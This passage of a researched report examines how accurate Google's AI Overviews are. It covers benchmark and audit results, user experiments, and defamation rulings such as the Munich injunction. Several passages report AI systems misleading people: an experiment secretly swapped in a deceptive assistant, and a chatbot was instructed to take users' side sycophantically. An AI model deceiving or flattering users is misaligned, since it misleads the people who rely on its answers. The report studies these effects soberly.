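The Times also reported that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own analysis, and included Google's explanation that AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone because they draw on Search. Other outlets repeated the number. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) used it to rebut Google's criticism of Oumi, as if the company's own tests had found worse accuracy.

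The number almost certainly comes from a public benchmark. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) scores Gemini 3 Pro at 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, which leaves 27.9%. Google advertised the same score when it launched the model, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. SimpleQA Verified tests what a model can recall without a search tool, so it is closer to a closed-book exam than to an AI Overview.

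Haas and colleagues' scoring method combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. A model therefore loses points when it admits it doesn't know, so the remaining 27.9% doesn't consist only of wrong answers. According to The Decoder, Search was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3 than the one Google tested.

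A Google DeepMind benchmark resembles AI Overviews more closely because it gives the model a search tool. It asks questions that require several searches, such as the sum of three boxers' birth years. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But every model tested uses the same search tool, so the result is weak evidence about Google's own retrieval or its decisions about when to show an overview. Google publishes accuracy scores for its models much more readily than for the search feature built on them.

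### One unsupported claim in nine, or one in three

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test, using another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to extract 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches and judge whether the cited pages supported each one.

| What the cited pages did | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Supported the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Supported it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
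| Disagreed with one another about it | 1.4% |
| Contradicted it | 2.7% |
| Didn't address it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. In one case, an overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In another, an overview named a website as a seller of festival tickets. None of the cited pages mentioned the site, though it may well have sold them.

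The researchers acknowledge that some of the 11.0% results from their method. Their software didn't read pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. An overview could also give the correct temperature at the time of the search but fail the check because the cited forecast had changed by the time the software downloaded it. Only 48% of claims passed in the "climate" category, which was mostly weather queries.

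Xu and colleagues checked their judge model more thoroughly than Oumi checked its own. Two people reviewed 100 verdicts, 20 from each row of the table, and agreed with the model on 98. Both mistakes favoured Google. The step that extracted the claims was less reliable. It missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of overviews, so those facts were never checked.

The biggest known difference between the two methods is that Xu and colleagues gave the judge the full text of nearly all the pages outside social media, while Oumi gave it only the linked passages. Suppose an overview makes ten claims, the linked passages support seven, and the rest of the text on those pages supports two more. Oumi would call 30% of the claims unsupported, and Xu and colleagues 10%. Xu and colleagues also accepted vague support, which Oumi may have treated more strictly. They asked about trending topics, which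 have plenty of recent news coverage, while Oumi used SimpleQA, which favours obscure facts. Neither team tried the other's method on its own overviews, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

Xu and colleagues found no unsupported claims in 41.9% of overviews, surprisingly close to the 44% of correct overviews that had none in Oumi's second round. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 13 claims each, and 11% of all claims were unsupported. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random, only about 22% of the overviews would have had none, so these claims were clustered in some overviews. The unsupported claims in Oumi's sample must have clustered even more, or its overviews must have been shorter.

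Google responded to the Washington University results by saying that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on additional searches, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The use of several pages doesn't explain much, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages they could read. If the system used pages it didn't cite, the claim may be true, but a reader can't check it from the links.

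Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%, though this result comes from only 74 overviews. Google may hold health claims to a stricter standard, as its policy on "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) queries suggests.

### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues used people instead of AI judges for most of their measures. On 8 and 9 April 2025, their software entered 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care into Google. About two-thirds were real queries from a public Bing dataset, and the rest were variations the researchers wrote to see whether the wording mattered. An overview appeared for 84% of the questions, far above the rate for trending health searches, probably because every query was a full question.

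On 322 pages, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, and the two answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases. One answer directly contradicted the other in 1.8% of cases, for example on whether feta cheese is safe during pregnancy, and the numbers didn't match in 18.7%. Another 11.8% had other mismatches, such as different conditions or levels of risk. People who read only the highlighted text would have seen inconsistencies in 40.7% of cases.

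The comparison can't show which answer was wrong, so it doesn't give an error rate, but it does allow a rough estimate of the minimum. If at least one answer was wrong whenever the two contradicted each other or gave different numbers, the two features' error rates on these pages add up to at least 20.5%. If the features were equally accurate, as Google had said of them in general, each would be wrong at least 10% of the time. The true minimum is probably lower, because reputable sources can give different figures for something like how long baby acne lasts.

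Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised the reader to consult a professional. Google says in its policy that overviews on such subjects often include this kind of advice, but 11% is hard to describe as "often". Hu and colleagues admit that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice, and a warning under every answer would soon become easy to ignore.

Other results were better for Google. Nearly 97% of overviews were highly relevant, and using "safe" or "unsafe" in the question made no statistically significant difference to whether the answer was positive or negative. Among the most frequently cited websites, social media and shopping sites accounted for 17% of the overviews' citations and 35% of the ordinary links, so a parent who skips the overview and clicks on links won't necessarily find better advice.

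### News

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, but not AI Overviews. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, found significant problems in 45% of the responses.

Library Learning Space reports that serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of responses and major accuracy problems affected 20%, so the overall result doesn't mean that AI gets almost half the news wrong. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, largely because of its sourcing. Gemini's result doesn't apply to AI Overviews, which use different systems and may not appear for breaking news. The broadcasters also have a stake in the findings, since they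 want more control over how AI companies use their reporting.

The EBU (2025) wrote that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a lot since the 2025 results, so the 45% figure may no longer describe them.

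NPR ran a smaller test in July 2026 that did include AI Overviews. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Google showed an overview for 27 of the questions, and most of these overviews debunked the false story. One corrected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them failed to debunk the false story.

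Unlike Oumi, NPR compared the AI summaries with ordinary links. The summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo combined failed to challenge the false stories more often than the links did. The comparison favored the links, because a results page passed if even one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it, while each AI summary had to pass on its own. The samples were also small. If Google had debunked 70% of the stories in its 27 overviews, the margin of error would have been about 17 percentage points.

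Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative, and argued that many of the failed responses, some of which it had already updated, provided useful context and links. After NPR showed Microsoft its product's failures, the same queries stopped producing AI summaries. Publishing a test's exact questions therefore makes the test hard to repeat, because a company can improve its score on those questions without improving anything else.

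### Wrong answers per day

Many reports turned Oumi's percentage into a number of wrong answers. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Chandler assumed that 50% of them show an overview and that 9% of overviews are wrong, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 616 million a day. Replacing Chandler's 50% with the 13.7% activation rate that Xu and colleagues measured lowers the estimate to about 169 million a day.

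TechSpot estimated 57 million wrong overviews an hour, or nearly 1.4 billion a day, which assumes that every search shows an overview and that one in ten is wrong. The Times itself wrote "tens of millions" an hour. Chandler's assumptions give about 26 million an hour, but the figure falls to 7 million if overviews appear in 13.7% of searches.

The error rate matters just as much, so the table shows wrong answers per day at three possible rates. The 6% rate is a rough adjustment for faults in SimpleQA, and the 3% rate is a guess at what might happen if everyday searches were much easier.

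| Activation rate | 3% wrong | 6% wrong | 9% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.7% | 56 million | 113 million | 169 million |
| 50% | 205 million | 411 million | 616 million |

None of these is a measurement. The 50% is an assumption. The 13.7% comes from a list of trending queries, half of them about sport, which counts each query about equally no matter how many people typed it. Suppose 99 people search for "weather" and get no overview, and one person asks why the sky is blue and gets one. Half of the distinct queries produced an overview, but only 1% of the searches did. The 9% comes from a different set of questions, and Google has changed its model since Oumi's test. Multiplying the three numbers treats them as if they described the same searches.

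The calculation still shows how many wrong answers a small error rate can produce. Even with the lowest figures in the table, Google would show more than 50 million wrong answers a day. A real estimate would require checking a random sample of the overviews people actually see, so that popular searches count more. Only Google has the records to do that.

### The figures side by side

| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by |
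| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1 in 7 million (Google) | Queries on which Google found a policy violation | Unique queries that produced an overview |
| 91% (Oumi) | Overviews with the correct answer | SimpleQA overviews that Oumi could assess |
| 39% (Oumi) | Overviews with the correct answer and every claim supported | SimpleQA overviews that Oumi could assess |
| 67% (Oumi) | Claims that the cited passages support | All claims in those overviews |
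| 72.1%, often reported as 28% wrong (Google DeepMind) | Gemini 3 Pro's score for answers from memory | SimpleQA Verified questions, without search |
| 11.0% (Xu and colleagues) | Claims that the cited pages contradict, disagree about or don't address | 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches |
| 41.9% (Xu and colleagues) | Overviews with every claim supported | 7,491 overviews on trending searches |
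| 32.3% (Hu and colleagues) | Pages where the overview and the featured snippet are inconsistent | 322 pages on pregnancy and baby care that show both |
| 11% (Hu and colleagues) | Overviews that suggest consulting a professional | 1,272 overviews on pregnancy and baby care |
| 45% (EBU) | Responses with significant problems of any kind | News answers from four AI assistants, not AI Overviews |
| 169 million or 616 million a day | Wrong overviews, by multiplication | Nothing, since it is a total and not a rate |

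## How users respond to AI answers in experiments and surveys

A wrong AI answer hurts someone only if that person believes it and acts on it. Researchers have tested fairly often whether people believe AI answers, but much less often whether they act on them.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and a search page to answer it with. One group got ordinary links. Another also got an AI overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the question directly.

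The incorrect overview reduced the share of people who answered correctly from 65.9% with links alone to 43.2%, a drop of about 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. People who saw the overview were about as confident as those who had only links (5.27 against 5.33 on a seven-point scale), but fewer of them opened any search result (64% against 85%).

An AI assistant's good record may make its users easier to mislead. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly replaced with a deceptive one in the last round. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence didn't fall. Suppose a company halves its assistant's error rate from 10% to 5%, and users respond by checking 10%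 of answers instead of 40%. If checking always catches a mistake, the share of answers that mislead someone falls only from 6% to 4.5%.

### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how people behave in their own searches. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in desktop Chrome and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. They had planned for about 1,500 participants in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*.

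The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. For 396 of them, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search.

On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, not counting advertisements, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were hidden. The overviews therefore reduced these clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without such a click from 54% to 72%, an increase of 33%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary of their research, Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% reduction in clicks and a 34.5% increase in searches without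 one.

Overviews appeared on about 42% of the participants' searches, much closer to the 50% Chandler assumed when estimating wrong answers per day than to the 13.7% measured on trending queries.

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that both a click and the lack of one can have more than one meaning. Someone who reads a museum's correct opening time and leaves without clicking has been well served, but someone who believes a wrong opening time also leaves without clicking. The fall in clicks shows that fewer people opened another page where they might have noticed a mistake, but it doesn't show that anyone was misled.

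In a survey at the end, both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, with no meaningful difference between them. Over 95% of people in each group either hadn't noticed a change to their search pages or weren't sure.

People sent to AI Mode rated satisfaction and quality more than a point lower, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and many removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who left probably disliked AI Mode most, so the ratings may understate the dissatisfaction. But the extension forced AI Mode on people even when they only wanted to find their bank's website, so this result is weak evidence of how people respond when they choose it.

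### Google's claim that users are happier

Google wrote in May 2024 that user feedback showed higher satisfaction with search results when people had AI Overviews. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) added that people were "happier with the experience" and searching more than ever. Neither post explained who was compared with whom.

Google's claims and Agarwal and Sen's findings could both be right. Google made its first claim in the month of the US launch, when much of its feedback may have come from volunteers and early users. The field experiment took place about twenty months later, with paid participants on desktop computers who were already used to the feature. People can like gaining a feature and still not miss it during two weeks without it.

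The measures probably differ too. Google may ask people about a search they have just made, whereas Agarwal and Sen asked people to rate two weeks of searching overall, and most of those searches had no overview. Suppose an overview raises satisfaction with a search by 0.1 points out of 5. Averaged over all searches, the gain is about 0.04 points. If about 320 people in each group answered the survey and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on the difference would be 0.14 points, too large to detect the gain. A company that surveyed 100,000 people in each group would have a margin of 0.008 points and could easily detect it. Google's claim would then be true, but the gain would do little to offset the harm from wrong answers.

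The experiment is also weak evidence against Google's claim that people search more. Participants who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, 5 more than those who didn't, with a margin of error of about 17 on that difference. The experiment would probably not have detected a 10% increase in searching. More searching isn't always a good sign, because people also search again when the first answer didn't help.

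Google's claim that overviews lead to better clicks has less support. Reid defined quality clicks as those where people don't quickly click back. PPC Land reports that people with and without overviews were about equally likely to return to the results or leave a site within ten seconds, and that they spent similar amounts of time on sites.

### People distrust the summaries but rarely open the sources

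Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Participants clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to results pages that had one.

| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
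| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The Pew Research Center study did not assign overviews at random, and simple questions might both trigger an overview and need no click. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for query length and form. They also had to fetch the results pages again in April, so some pages may have changed since participants saw them. Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The field experiment partly answers that objection, because it used random assignment and also found a large fall in clicks. In that experiment, links inside overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

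Few people who have seen AI search summaries trust them a lot, so strong trust doesn't explain why people skip the sources. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Among those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. One in five found them extremely or very useful, and 52% found them somewhat useful.

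Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults said they read these summaries in February 2026, including 72% of those under 30. In a May 2025 survey by the polling firm Morning Consult (2025), 10% said they always relied on the summary alone. But only 21% of Americans thought AI summaries should be the default way to present results, according to a February 2025 YouGov survey.

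Although 46% of people distrust the summaries, people open a cited source only 1% of the time. Some probably ignore the summary and go straight to the links. Many searches also aren't worth checking, because being wrong about something like an actor's age does no harm. The more worrying possibility is that people distrust AI summaries in general but believe the one they are reading, which a survey about general trust can't detect.

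### One-sided summaries

An AI summary can also influence people without containing a false statement. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, everyone saw the same 12 results in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four harms, and four were neutral.

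About four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of these results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary also appeared elsewhere on the page. The table shows how far people's answers moved towards the summary's position, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Measure, on a six-point scale | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
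| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use or consume it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Support for related policies | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The shifts in attitude were about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person past roughly 10% of other people. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

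Like the liver-test answers, such a summary could pass checks for both accuracy and claim support.

Participants in the experiment hadn't chosen the topic, couldn't click on the results and gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the effect might fade or shrink in ordinary use. A change of opinion also doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots persuaded some of them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The researchers found no correlation between the chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on actions.

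### Whether warnings help

A company that can't eliminate mistakes can tell users to check the answers. Google has said that AI Overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. But Gregory's 2026 Guardian investigation, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no such disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner, which republished the article, a disclaimer appeared only after users clicked "Show more", and it was below the rest of the answer in smaller, lighter type. It told readers to consult a professional for medical advice and warned that AI responses may include mistakes.

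Google didn't deny this, but replied that overviews often mention seeking medical attention in the answer itself, "when appropriate". In the April 2025 audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, 11% of overviews suggested consulting a professional.

Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told the Guardian that disclaimers disrupt people's automatic trust and make them engage more critically. Most of the experiments, however, suggest that moving the warning to the top would have little effect, though the change seems sensible and would have little downside for Google.

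Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had people read a misleading article about economics that ChatGPT had written. Some then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no significant effect on their trust in AI or their reliance on the article. A longer passage explaining beforehand why AI gets things wrong lowered trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the misleading claims afterwards did reduce its influence, though a search engine's operator can do this only after identifying the wrong answer.

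*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between trust and influence. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they were still about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make up with the other person. This result might not carry over to search, because flattery may be harder to resist than a wrong fact.

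Other studies have less clear findings. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 imaginary medical chats and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. The researchers didn't vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so they couldn't isolate the disclaimers' effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. By contrast, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that a disclaimer made people less likely to adopt the AI's figure outright when estimating a number. Warnings may work better when people already have their own estimate.

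Besides a warning, Bink and colleagues tested a chatbot that coached people in judging sources but wouldn't answer the question. A third group saw this chatbot beside the wrong overview, and 52.2% of them answered correctly, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over the overview alone. People spent about three minutes chatting, and one told the chatbot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Only 42% of the group opened a search result.

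Even a fairly effective warning wouldn't justify a much lower launch threshold. In the earlier paracetamol example, the simple cost-based rule allows an error rate of 1%. If a warning leads 10% of readers to check and avoid the harm, the expected harm from a mistake falls from 99 to 89.1 times the benefit, and the tolerable error rate rises to about 1.1%. If half of all readers check, it rises to about 2%. These figures leave out the time readers spend checking correct answers.

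### From false beliefs to injuries

None of these studies measured how often AI answers injure people. For an answer to injure someone, it must be wrong on a question that matters, and the person must believe it, act on it and be harmed as a result. The experiments mostly measure belief. Suppose a million people see a wrong health answer and 23% are misled, as in Bink and colleagues' study. There would be 2,300 injuries if 1 in 100 of those 230,000 people acted on the answer and got hurt, but only 23 if 1 in 10,000 did, and the experiments give no basis for choosing between these rates.

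Even the 23% figure may not hold for real patients. Bink and colleagues' participants earned £1 for a task of about seven minutes and had no personal stake in the answer. Someone with severe back pain might check the answer more carefully, or might be desperate enough to believe any hopeful one.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Spearing and colleagues chose an economic topic partly to avoid exposing people to misinformation that could directly harm them, such as false health claims. It would be unethical to give parents a wrong paracetamol dose to see how many used it, so experiments provide the least evidence about how people respond to the most dangerous mistakes.

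Field experiments study answers that people would have seen anyway, but they are too small to detect rare injuries. Agarwal and Sen's control group made roughly 15,000 searches that displayed an AI overview. Even if the researchers had followed up every one and found no injuries, they could only have concluded from the 3/*n* rule that the injury rate was below about 1 in 5,000 searches.

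## Injuries, court rulings and regulators' findings

Court files describe harm to particular people that researchers could not ethically cause in an experiment, but most of this material is allegation. A complaint or criminal charge gives one side's account, and a judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit has only assumed that the account is true to decide whether the case can continue.

### A fake football player

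In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged a man with fraud for allegedly posing as a football player for the San Francisco 49ers. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that he and an 18-year-old partner took roughly $1.3 million from at least 26 women. According to the government's account in Fortune (2026), the scheme began in February 2022. He allegedly met most of the women through dating apps, convinced many of them that the relationship was sincere, and presented the partner as his investment adviser. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon's *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026) notes that a criminal complaint is only an accusation.

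AI plays a small part in the allegations. Some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online. Because of his false posts, the court document alleges, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. He also posted screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Dupré cites. In the quoted passage, he lied on social media and automated systems repeated the lies. Dupré's headline calls the overviews "poisoned", which suggests a more deliberate attempt to manipulate Google.

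His supposed football career was a data void, since the web would have had almost nothing about it except what he wrote himself. An overview that cited his own profiles would pass a check of whether its sources supported its claims. A careful person might check the team's roster and notice that his name was missing, but a system that summarises pages about him may never retrieve a page that doesn't mention him.

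These allegations don't show how much money anyone lost because of the overviews. The alleged fraud began more than two years before AI Overviews launched in the US, so it didn't depend on them, and ordinary links could have led to the same false profiles. But a woman who looked him up because she doubted him was relying on the answer far more than a fan checking the squad would.

### Defamation suits in North America

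Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges the most specific financial losses. PPC Land reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to the company's complaint, former customers had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that it was false.

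The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court in a decision that concerned only procedure. The blog describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

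Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports the Canadian fiddler's account that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview in December 2025 and then cancelled his concert. He claimed the overview falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online. The First Nation later apologised publicly, which is stronger evidence than the lawsuit that somebody believed the overview and acted on it.

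MacIsaac sued in February 2026 for $1.5 million, and a notice filed on 29 July ended the case, according to 105.9 The Region (2026). Claimants may end a suit because they settled privately or gave up, so the notice doesn't show who was right.

James Keene's case has produced a more substantial ruling. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then, in prison, helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, as dramatized in the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports his allegations that in May and June 2025, overviews for searches such as "Jimmy Keene net worth" stated that he was serving life without parole, in one case for murdering three women. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that made none of these false statements. The system may have confused Keene with the man he informed on, since pages about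 one often mention the other.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let the claim proceed on three of the four overviews. The other stated that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to what he had admitted.

Google argued that nobody would take overviews as statements of fact because a disclaimer says they "may include mistakes". Durkin replied that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, which he couldn't settle at that stage. Google also argued that readers could check the linked page. Durkin thought that many ordinary users would have no reason to, and that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. Pew Research Center found that people rarely click on the cited sources, which supports his view.

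Google relied on a 2025 Georgia case that OpenAI had won. In that case, a journalist had deliberately used ChatGPT, knew that it had invented things before and had seen several warnings. Durkin considered this quite different from an ordinary Google search by someone looking for facts. A disclaimer may therefore protect a company less when the AI feature is on by default than when users choose to use a chatbot, which gives Google a legal reason to apply a stricter launch threshold to AI Overviews.

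Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). It alleges that false overviews continued until late September 2026, including one in June that again described him as serving life in prison. Because the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. His main evidence is that he complained three times in 2025 and, he says, received apologies. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

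In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused in July to dismiss a conservative activist's claim over false statements by Google's AI. This ruling, too, only let the case continue, and the judge did not find that Google had defamed anyone.

PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the US over two years, but that count doesn't measure the error rate. A person who sues has to discover the false answer, keep proof of it and pay a lawyer. Six suits would mean 60 victims if one in ten sues, and 60,000 if one in 10,000 does. MacIsaac learned of the overview about him because the concert's organisers confronted him, but someone who loses a job interview because of a similar false answer may never find out.

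### Why a German court treated an overview as Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two related publishing companies. The ruling attracted wide attention in June. The court's theory of liability was unusual, though *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the error itself was ordinary.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes searches in January 2026 for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices, including subscription traps and invoices after phone calls that customers couldn't remember. One advised readers not to pay. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business, and it mentioned neither publisher.

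The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

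German law had given Google considerable protection for search results because other people write the pages, but the court thought an AI Overview was different.

| What Google displays | Where the content comes from | When Google becomes responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search results | Other people's websites | After a specific warning about an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete suggestions | Google's software, using people's past searches | Generally after Google learns of a possible violation |
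| AI Overviews, in the Munich ruling | Google's AI, which evaluates and combines pages | Google is directly responsible, though the court left open whether its duty to check begins only after a complaint |

The overview used its own words and structure, gave advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the supposed connection with the other business. The court attributed the statements to Google because only Google controls the AI and its algorithms. It added that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, and that people don't need overviews to use the web.

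Google argued that users know they have to check AI answers against the links. The court replied that users' chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false headline that is understandable on its own. It also said that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Another part of the ruling may matter just as much for testing, because it means an overview could summarise its sources faithfully, score 100% on claim support and still be unlawful. Google pointed to real complaints in customer reviews and forums, including some about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received. But several of the overview's claims were factual and damaging, so the court required Google to show that they were probably true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough.

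The court forbade Google to repeat eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to ban two others, including the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, which the publishers hadn't shown to be false. The order is an interim injunction, which requires less proof than a full trial, and it awarded no damages.

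Google told The Decoder that it designs overviews to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That doesn't address the finding that some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google also said it intended to appeal, according to a June update by Xpert.Digital (2026), so a higher court may still disagree.

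### Liability for each false statement

A launch threshold based on an average allows some false accusations, each of which may give somebody a legal claim. If a search engine produces 10 million different answers a year about named people and businesses, and 99.999% of them contain no false accusation, 100 people or businesses may still be able to sue. A judge hearing one of those cases doesn't count the answers without false accusations in the company's favor.

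Improving the average doesn't remove the conflict. If a new model reduces the 100 false accusations to 50, the upgrade is clearly better overall. But if 30 of those 50 concern people whom the old model described correctly, those 30 people can still sue over the harm the upgrade caused.

A company could treat damages as a business expense and keep using the cost-based rule. If a correct answer earns it 1 cent and a false accusation costs it $100 on average, including cases where nobody sues, it can tolerate about one false accusation in 10,000 answers. If the average cost is $10,000, it can tolerate one in a million. Damages bring the company's cost of a mistake closer to the victim's, but only to the extent that victims find out and sue.

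An injunction is harder to fit into an average because it bans particular statements entirely. In Munich, Google argued that the disputed text had already disappeared. The court said this was not enough, because Google had made no binding promise and its algorithms might produce the claims again. Keene alleges a recurrence of this kind. The safest way to obey an injunction is probably to withhold overviews on searches for the plaintiff's name, which means the court has in effect imposed a small query exclusion.

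Strict liability for accusations can also harm users. The women who looked up the supposed football player would have benefited from an overview that warned of a possible scam. But a wrong warning can lead to a lawsuit, while a man falsely described as a star athlete is unlikely to complain. A company that cares only about defamation will therefore suppress accusations, including true ones, and leave flattering errors alone. Google told the Munich court that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence.

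Defamation law also protects only the person an answer describes. A reader misled by an answer, such as a patient who relied on one of the liver-test ranges that Google withdrew in January 2026, would need a different kind of claim.

### Duties before a launch

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search. Their operators must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce these risks.

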